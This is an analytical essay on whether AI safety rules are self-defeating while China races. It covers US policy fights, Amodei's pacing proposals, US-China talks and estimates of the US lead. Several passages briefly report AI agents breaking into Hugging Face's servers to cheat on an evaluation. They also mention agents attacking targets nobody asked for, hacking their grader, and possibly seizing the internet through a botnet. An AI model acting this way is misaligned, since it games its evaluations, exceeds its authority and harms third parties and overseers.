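# Including China in AI safety talks, and the argument that safety rules are self-defeating while rivals race

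## The objection and the background needed to judge it

The China objection is the argument that AI safety regulation is self-defeating because China will not comply, so any country that regulates its own AI companies will fall behind China without making anyone safer. Alvin Wang Graylin, who disagrees with the argument, summarized it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* as "if we slow down, China won't, and they're going to win the race." People raise it against proposals ranging from a duty to test a model before release to an international agreement on the pace of research.

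The dispute is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising research or operating a computer, whereas most older AI systems did only one. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (part of SpaceX) build such models. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

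American companies have more computing power and capital than Chinese ones. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, this would give the United States the decisive advantage if nothing else mattered, but Chinese policymakers and companies are mostly competing instead to make models efficient, get people and firms to use them, and build AI into physical machines. They chose these goals partly because computing power is scarce, and American export controls, which legally limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, add to the scarcity. Chinese companies also favour open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed ones. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, which limits what any later rule can do about it.

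### Rules, commitments and risks

A safety rule is a binding legal duty on AI developers. It may require them to disclose information, test models before release, obtain a licence or keep training within a limit. A safety commitment is a promise by a state or company about how it will develop or use AI, and it may or may not be binding. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI made such commitments when they signed a White House accord in 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the accord as covering internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. It is voluntary, though the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

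The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. The China objection is raised mostly against rules on misuse and malfunction. Misuse includes cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. How easily someone can misuse a model depends on what safeguards its developer builds in and how well it tests them, and rules can influence both.

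The malfunction that worries people most is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A small-scale warning came in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he reported similar, less severe incidents at his own company. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

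An AI race between armed forces adds the risk of military accidents. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that commanders in a race will hand too many decisions to AI systems because they are faster than people. They point to the war in Ukraine, where both sides fly drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. They also fear that a state might strike first if it believes its rival is close to a decisive AI weapon. Safety rules for companies address these dangers only indirectly. Reducing them depends mostly on restraint by governments, which is one reason to talk to China.

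### Four premises

Taken apart, the objection rests on four premises:

1. Safety rules slow the country that adopts them.
2. China will not slow down.
3. Losing the lead costs more than the rules gain in safety.
4. No agreement could bind China.

How much a safety rule slows AI development depends on the rule. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and a limit on the overall pace of the frontier. The last two are designed to slow development. The other three take staff time and may cause some delay, but how much would have to be measured. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls the effect of AI safety measures on the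 race "so small that even the sign is uncertain."

A safety rule can slow the leader without eliminating its lead, which is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader is six months ahead. A test that delays every release by a month, but doesn't delay work on the next model, reduces the lead once, to five months. A rule that permanently cuts the leader's pace by a tenth reduces the lead by about 1.2 months each year, so the follower catches up after five years. The objection therefore holds only if the loss is large compared with the lead or continues long enough to use it up.

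The premise about China can mean that China would refuse to slow down if the United States slowed down alone, or that it would refuse on any terms. The case against acting alone needs only the first, weaker claim, which is easier to believe. Hajdari (2026) reported in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. But she also noted that Chinese models must clear government safety and content reviews before release, so a country can have rules without slowing down.

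Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape its rules and norms. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the country needs to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models turns into military domination. Arbel and Tokson go further and deny that the race has a finish line. They argue that AI knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader who speeds up speeds up its competitors too.

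Much depends on recursive self-improvement, because if each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, a short lead could grow into a long one. Arbel and Tokson doubted this in May 2026, expecting hardware and electricity to hold progress back. Four months later Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. This makes the worry about short leads harder to dismiss than it was in the spring, but it does not show that leads will last, since Chinese developers can use AI in the same way.

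An agreement could fail to bind China because China would not sign it, or because China would sign and then cheat undetected. The remedy for cheating is verification, or checking that each party keeps its commitments. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement, but he lists verification among the difficulties.

The argument against a country acting alone depends on the claims about speed, China's pace and the harm of losing the lead, and it fails if any of them is false. The fourth claim, that no agreement could bind China, is a response to the proposal that the countries slow down together. Anyone who accepts the first three claims but rejects the fourth has a reason to negotiate with China.

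### Two conclusions that people run together

One conclusion people draw from these premises is that "we lose", because the rival gets the more powerful AI and gains an economic and military advantage. Another is that the world is less safe, because the less careful party builds the most powerful system. President Trump moved from the first conclusion to the second in September 2026. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, reported that he worried about ceding America's edge over China and said that winning would help address the risks.

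A safety rule is self-defeating only if it makes the world less safe. Similarly, a limit on factory emissions defeats its purpose if it drives a factory abroad, where the factory pollutes twice as much, but not if it only eliminates jobs. Showing that a safety rule would cut into the United States' lead therefore doesn't show that the rule is self-defeating. The smaller lead is a drawback to weigh against the rule's benefits, and it may outweigh them.

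Losing the lead would make the world less safe only if Chinese developers were less careful than the Americans they overtook, and by enough to outweigh whatever safety the rule had gained. Care plausibly does make a difference. Amodei argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

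It is less clear which country's labs are more careful. Hajdari cites industry observers who say that many Chinese labs lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, was blocked by their safeguards, and turned to an open model from China (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). One incident cannot show which country's industry is more careful, but it fits poorly with the assumption that whatever America builds first will be the safe version.

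A country can also win and leave the world less safe if it keeps its lead by racing, meaning that it gives up safety measures or time to be first. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through AI dominance. He thinks dismantling it produces shared danger instead.

The distinction is weaker for someone who thinks Chinese dominance would itself be a catastrophe, because they would count losing the race as a loss of safety too. That view is coherent, but it requires weighing the danger of a hostile power with advanced AI against the danger of AI that nobody controls. Bauschard's challenge also applies to it. He asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to decide the contest between the two countries.

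### Three policies

The objection is strongest against a rule that one country adopts alone. If Congress enacted the testing and auditing duty from Amodei's list, American companies would have to spend time and money on it, Chinese companies would not, and the Chinese government would have promised nothing in return. Whether the objection holds would then depend on how much the rule delayed American companies, how large their lead was, and how much safety the rule added.

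A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development. If several countries agree to one, as in Amodei's proposed "speed limit" for the United States and China, the complaint that only one side would slow down does not apply. Supporters of such plans often accept much of the objection. According to a Fudan University analysis of a pause that Anthropic proposed in 2026, the company reasoned that a lab that stops alone falls behind its competitors without achieving its safety aims, so well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop together, under effective verification. The remaining objection is that no agreement could bind China. If China could cheat without detection, a country that kept its word would be in the same position as one that had slowed down alone.

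The objection hardly applies to talks alone. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold an AI dialogue on risks and benefits and to set up an incident channel, an agreed line through which governments warn each other of serious AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both. Neither obliges any company to train less or test more, so neither slows development, and China has little to violate. Unofficial dialogue, in which scientists, former officials or other experts meet without speaking for their governments, commits governments to even less.

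Trump nevertheless cited the American lead as a reason not to cooperate with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said the day after the summit (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). His concern is giving away knowledge, and that risk depends on what the talks disclose. Joint research on new models could reveal a lot, while a warning that an AI system is attacking power stations would reveal very little about how to build such a system.

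### The same argument in Beijing

An official in Beijing could make the same argument: Chinese safety rules would slow China, the United States will not slow down, falling further behind would do more harm than the rules would do good, and no agreement could bind Washington. China's position differs somewhat because it is trying to catch up rather than protect a lead. But the official could support the claim that the United States will not slow down by quoting its president, who said in the same remarks that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes."

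American proposals for a slowdown meet suspicion in China for related reasons. Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that the proposals had come across there as an attempt to preserve the American lead, in line with the limits on chip sales. Amodei's proposal gives some ground for that reading because it pairs coordination with continued export controls. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that those controls were still in dispute when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19.

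Each government can thus treat the other's refusal as proof that restraint is pointless. Arbel and Tokson describe this as a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to defend itself look like threats to the other and provoke a response. If they are right, China's pace is partly a reaction to America's, which weakens the premise that China will not slow down.

"How much speed a safety rule costs, and how large the lead is" covers the evidence on whether safety rules slow the country that adopts them. "What China requires of its own AI companies" and "What Chinese leaders and experts say about AI risk and slowing down" cover whether China will slow down. "When competition makes safety rules self-defeating" covers the trade-off between keeping a lead and gaining safety. "What talks with China have produced since 2023" and "Which commitments rivals can accept and check" address the claim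 that no agreement could bind China.

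## Who makes the objection, and what it has done to proposed rules

### The argument at full strength

The China objection is strongest when it comes from someone who believes that advanced AI is very dangerous. AI may soon become the main source of military and economic power. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared a country that lacks such AI, or trails by three years, to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also feared that powerful AI would let autocracies repress their people more deeply, perhaps permanently. If China built such AI first and kept others from following, no later American law could repair the damage. A rule that delayed American companies by three months would then do far more harm than good if those months decided the outcome, however sensible the rule was in itself.

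A lead also gives a developer time to be cautious. A developer six months ahead can spend three months on testing and still be first, while one level with its rival can hardly spare a week. Anthropic made a related point in a paper on what US-China competition might look like in 2028, where it wanted democracies to hold a commanding lead, partly to avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck" contest. On this view, a rule that shortens the lead today improves safety while models are still fairly weak, but uses up time that developers will need when models are far more dangerous.

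This version of the argument holds only if a lead of months can turn into lasting power and the rule would delay the leader by months rather than days. It also depends on the leader using its lead for safety when the time comes, because a country that never slows down gets no extra safety from being ahead.

### Three essays, three different arguments

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made an early and blunt version of the objection in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He thought the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it and the West would not. He wanted American companies to build as fast as they could, and took Ronald Reagan's aim of winning the Cold War as his model. His case relies on the premises that China will not slow down and that losing the lead would do more harm than safety rules would do good. He readily accepted the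 second because he thought the rules would do almost no good. He called the fear that AI might kill humanity a category error, arguing that a machine is not alive and does not want anything. Readers who disagree with him about that still have to weigh the harm of losing the lead against the benefit of safety rules.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a very different argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to be able to do an AI researcher's job by about 2027, after which automated researchers might make a decade of progress in a year or less. If so, a lead of a few months could be decisive. But he took loss of control seriously, and he wanted a long lead partly to have time to work on it. He also wanted much more government involvement, including strict security at labs that he accused of leaving their secrets open to Chinese theft.

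Aschenbrenner relied more openly than Andreessen on the premise that no agreement could bind China. He thought a safety treaty was fanciful, because any government that understood the technology well enough to fear it would also understand what it could gain by breaking out of the treaty first. But he thought a stable arrangement might become possible once the United States was clearly ahead.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is mostly about the benefits of AI, but it also describes a strategy in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly and block or delay rivals' access to chips. The coalition would use the resulting military superiority as a threat, and a share of AI's benefits as an incentive, to get more countries to join. The strategy assumes that an autocracy in the lead would do great harm, and that autocracies will not hold back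 out of goodwill. Amodei did not present it as a reason to reject safety rules.

Of the three, only Andreessen used competition with China to argue against safety regulation in general. None of them worked out how much delay a safety rule would cause, although the objection depends on that delay.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 set off the first big American fight over a safety rule for frontier AI. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024.

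China was a minor theme in the fight over the bill. OpenAI came closest to making the objection, in a letter from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because the technology mattered to national security and American competitiveness. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Other opponents talked mainly about harm to open-source developers, universities and start-ups.

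Amodei has since written that he had mixed feelings about the bill. He feared that a law written ahead of time would create low-value compliance work and miss the real sources of risk. After the bill was amended, he told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, though a smaller model could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used for anything risky. He did not base the veto on China. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law focused on disclosure, which Anthropic supported. The veto is therefore weak evidence that the China objection defeats safety rules, since worries about California's economy and about which models the bill covered explain it well enough.

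### Paris, the states and the AI Action Plan

The objection became much more prominent in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. At the AI Action Summit in Paris that February, Vice President J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He warned other governments against cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian states, which most listeners took to mean China. But he spent more of the speech on European rules that burden American technology companies.

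The proposal was a non-binding declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed it, and the United States and Britain did not. This is little evidence of what China would do under a binding rule, but people who make the objection worry that China will stay out, and in this case it joined. Vance made the objection a few months later in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, when he asked what would happen if the United States paused and China did not.

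In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China win. OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws in March, also citing competition from China.

The opponents included many Republicans. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried that the ban would block laws that protect children and musicians, and a group of Republican governors defended the right of states to legislate. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The administration and the industry had strongly backed the China argument, but concerns about children and states' rights outweighed it.

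Trump tried again in November. He wrote that China would easily catch up unless a single federal standard replaced fifty state regimes, but Congress left the idea out of its annual defence bill. In December he signed an executive order that The Irish Times (2026) said was meant to hamper state efforts to regulate AI companies. The order set up a team in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and the states kept trying to regulate AI. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest such laws treated that summer's reports of AI agents hacking companies as a warning.

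The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is also narrower than the China objection. If the problem is that companies face fifty different sets of rules, a single federal safety law would fix it without removing any duty to test or disclose. Someone who cites China only against state laws has given no reason to oppose a federal one.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, the US administration told agencies to remove rules that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI regulations when awarding funding. But it also called for research on controlling AI systems and understanding their inner workings, government evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The administration therefore used competition with China to justify adopting some safety measures as well as dropping others. The plan set an agenda for agencies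 and put no new safety duty on developers.

The administration did not always put speed first either, despite competition with China. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Washington had twice intervened within five weeks to restrict or delay access to American frontier models.

### The September 2026 dispute

Over the summer of 2026, the heads of the leading companies came to favour a slowdown. In early June, Anthropic argued that the world would be better off if it could slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasted this with a report in which OpenAI said that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules. By mid-July, according to Axios, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei had each published similar, detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI.

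On July 28 employees of the frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wanted an international effort because they were worried about competitive pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an emerging view that no lab could slow down alone without falling behind. This is the China objection applied to companies instead of countries, and it led the signatories to ask for coordination rather than give up on slowing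 down.

In the second week of September, an Anthropic researcher resigned in public, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. His central claim was that developers must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

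Amodei proposed that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they had done so. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. In his view, current models show the problems clearly enough to study, so an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

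He set out three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors to do by themselves, so they would need the government's support.
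3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes Amodei's request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China." He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry called his essay proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony.

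Support from his American competitors came quickly. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access. The reply did not mention China. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, also responded favourably, and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) lists leaders at Google among the supporters.

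Trump answered the next day, at a golf tournament in Ireland. Superville and Tang reported that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen," and said twice that whoever wins with AI wins. This is close to Andreessen's argument that the race matters enormously and the dangers are mostly imaginary. Soon afterwards Trump said all the United States needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT," according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

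House Speaker Mike Johnson took a milder position. He wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" to keep AI from getting out of control, but he also wanted the country to keep its lead over China, since losing it would threaten national security. He proposed bringing the industry's leaders together and said nobody needed to panic. Unlike Trump's position, which gives no reason to want safety rules, Johnson's allows any rule that slows development only slightly. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials would meet that week to discuss next steps.

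Some Democrats wanted to campaign on the issue. Barack Obama had told them the week before to present voters with a plan for AI safety. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, criticised Republicans for letting members go home in late September. Garekar described Congress as divided and inactive, and thought significant legislation was unlikely before a major incident.

### What changed in Amodei's position

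Amodei has argued both for outrunning China and for slowing down, so both sides can quote him. In a January 2026 essay, he took a position about halfway between the two. According to Semafor's summary, he thought AI might be better than people at essentially everything within two years, and he wanted democracies to outpace autocracies, but carefully.

| | Rules for AI companies | China and other autocracies |
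|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | No call for a slowdown | Gain a clear advantage quickly; block or delay access to chips |
| January 2026 | Transparency rules and more safety research | Outpace them, carefully; keep chip controls |
| June 2026 | Mandatory outside testing; government power to block a release | Build a coalition of democracies and deny chips to adversaries; ideally every country joins in the end |
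| September 2026 | Outside evaluators inside companies; limits on the pace of progress | Try to coordinate, with checks on compliance; keep chip controls |

Chip controls appear in every row of the table, and in January he compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. But he changed his mind about how much to ask of American companies. In June he still thought that policy should not get ahead of the evidence and that AI should be regulated the way aircraft are, but three months later he wanted to limit the speed of AI progress.

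The two halves of the September position are consistent if chip controls lengthen the American lead by holding China back, and the United States can then give up part of that lead to work on safety. Amodei said that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." Aschenbrenner had made a similar argument about what a lead is for. The plan's weakness is that its third step needs help from China, which its chip controls are meant to hold back.

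Critics disagree about what is wrong with the combination. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supported export controls but thought the adversarial framing of Amodei's January essay would not lead to good outcomes. He also thought Amodei had in effect committed himself to racing by saying that others would go ahead anyway. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for a Cold War over AI. Amodei had told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China."

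Amodei has not accepted a halt by the United States alone. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build it first. Betz (2026) reported on December 7, in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. He therefore accepts the China objection to a unilateral pause but rejects it as a reason to leave American companies without binding rules.

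### Whose interests the arguments serve

Critics of the industry suspect that companies bring up China to escape regulation. OpenAI's submission to the White House in March 2025 supports this suspicion. The company asked for relief from state laws and for continued freedom to train on copyrighted work. It warned that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had that freedom and American ones did not. Copyright has little to do with AI safety, and a company that makes the same argument against unrelated rules is probably using it because it persuades people. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules.

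The suspicion fits the events of 2026 less well. The heads of three leading companies asked for regulation that would bind their own companies, and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators in. Anthropic has mostly cited competition with China as a reason for the government to do more. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, urged Congress to strengthen export controls on computing power and restrict exports of certain models' trained parameters. Still, the controls on computing power mainly burden chip sellers and Chinese labs, so Anthropic gave up little by asking for them.

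Some critics make the opposite charge, that leading companies want rules to keep rivals out. Vance told his audience in Paris to ask who benefits when a large incumbent requests a safety rule. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also drew attention to the timing. Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share sale, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, days before it raised the idea of a pause in June.

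The details of the rules are better evidence than the timing. Amodei's June proposal applied only to models above a threshold of computing power, and Lawfare noted that he had repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. A start-up building ordinary products would have no new duties. A challenger trying to catch up with Anthropic would eventually cross the threshold and face the same tests as Anthropic. Those tests would be a modest barrier, much smaller than the cost of the computing power itself.

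Limits on pace are more open to the charge. If every company slows down by the same amount, whoever is ahead stays ahead, and Amodei presented preserving commercial advantage as a merit of the plan. Altman and Musk supported it even though they were behind, which counts against the idea that it was a scheme to beat them. But all three would gain if the plan held back companies that have not yet reached the frontier.

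Chinese competitors, whose open-weight models compete with Anthropic's closed ones, have the best grounds for complaint. Anthropic has asked for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's, but Willison quotes the company's statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." Chip controls and limits on distillation may well be justified for security reasons, but they would also help Anthropic's business.

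Amodei has acknowledged that money influences the whole industry. In a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted in January, he wrote that AI is worth trillions of dollars a year and is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will struggle to restrain it at all. Both charges are partly true of particular companies at particular times. Neither is evidence of whether a safety rule would let China overtake the United States, and Trump and Johnson, who have no compliance costs to avoid, also make the China objection.

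### What voters say about the trade-off

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that focuses on competition with China, asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between two policies. The government could keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or it could let AI develop as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Keeping the rules was the choice of 80%, while 9% chose speed and the rest were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% chose the rules, as did 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents.

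That question did not mention China. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours more caution, did mention it in a poll that *Time* published in 2024. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building very powerful AI, through safety restrictions and aggressive testing. Only 23% wanted it to build such AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. In another question, three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred taking a careful approach over being the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the pollsters had described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose.

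In these polls, voters in both parties accept slower progress in return for safety, a view fairly close to Johnson's position and further from Trump's. The polls do not show that voters reject the China objection, because Gallup's respondents only had to accept slower development, and voters who chose restrictions in the institute's poll could assume that the United States would keep its advantage. People might answer differently if they were told that China would take the lead.

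## How much speed a safety rule costs, and how large the lead is

Whether a safety rule would let China catch up depends on how long the rule would delay American developers and how far ahead they are. Several groups estimated the lead in 2026, and most put it at three to seven months. There are far fewer figures for the delay, so it has to be estimated from what each rule requires.

### Estimates of the lead

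The newest estimate of the lead is about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight model on December 3 and found when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score. The open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index designed to compare models over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. By December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

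The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. It then grew by a day every day, since no better open-weight model came out. The gap therefore looks short just after a Chinese release and long just before the next one. Measured on their release days, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The gap shrank with each release, but three releases are too few to establish a trend.

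Averages are steadier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead used data on the length of tasks models can complete, measured in human working time, and put the gap at about 4.4 months.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on Epoch AI's cyber index in October, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested slightly older Chinese models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put them 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

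An older analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and got quite different answers depending on whether the test questions were public.

| Source | What it compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, on December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
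| AISI | Cyber tests | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyber index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

All these figures measure how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. The lead that matters for policy is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, and the two are equal only if both sides progress at the same pace. Mozilla's data suggest that they may not, since the length of task that open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would reach the closed models' current level in about 3.1 months, not 4.4, and would catch up with them in about 11 months. But such trends are fitted to data from short periods, and progress at the American frontier has sped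 up since the summer.

### Why the estimates differ

Every estimate in the table uses open-weight models as a stand-in for China, because the best ones are Chinese. Some Chinese developers, including Alibaba, keep some of their strongest models closed, so the table may overstate how far behind China is.

Counting unreleased American models would make the lead larger. Raschka warned that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. If the best internal American model were three months ahead of the best public one, and Chinese labs released their models without delay, a public lead of three months would be a real lead of six.

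Which lead matters depends on the danger. If the worry is that AI will speed up AI research, the lead in unreleased models matters, since developers can use those for research before anyone else sees them. For misuse by criminals, the relevant models are the ones anyone can download. Even a model half a year behind can build working attacks on a browser. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users.

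The measured lag also depends on the test. The LessWrong analysis found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model to public questions or accidentally train on them. If Chinese developers do this more than American ones, public benchmarks understate the lag.

A model's usefulness in real work is harder to measure than its performance on a benchmark. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that open models are always catching up because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A fixed set of tests misses this. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* notes that four benchmarks helped define the state of the art in 2023. Once every good model scores near the top of such a test, the test will show almost no gap between them, even if one model can do a week's work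 alone and another can't.

Distilling a rival's model can also make a follower look stronger than it would be on its own. Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers of large-scale distillation. A developer that depends on distillation can stay close behind for years and still struggle to take the lead, because it would then have no stronger model to copy.

None of these estimates accounts for how much AI each country can run. Bogaart and colleagues reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If one country can run seven times as many copies of an equally good model, it still has an advantage.

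A three-month lead is a cautious assumption for testing the China objection, because it is at the low end of the estimates and a shorter lead makes the objection stronger.

### What existing laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

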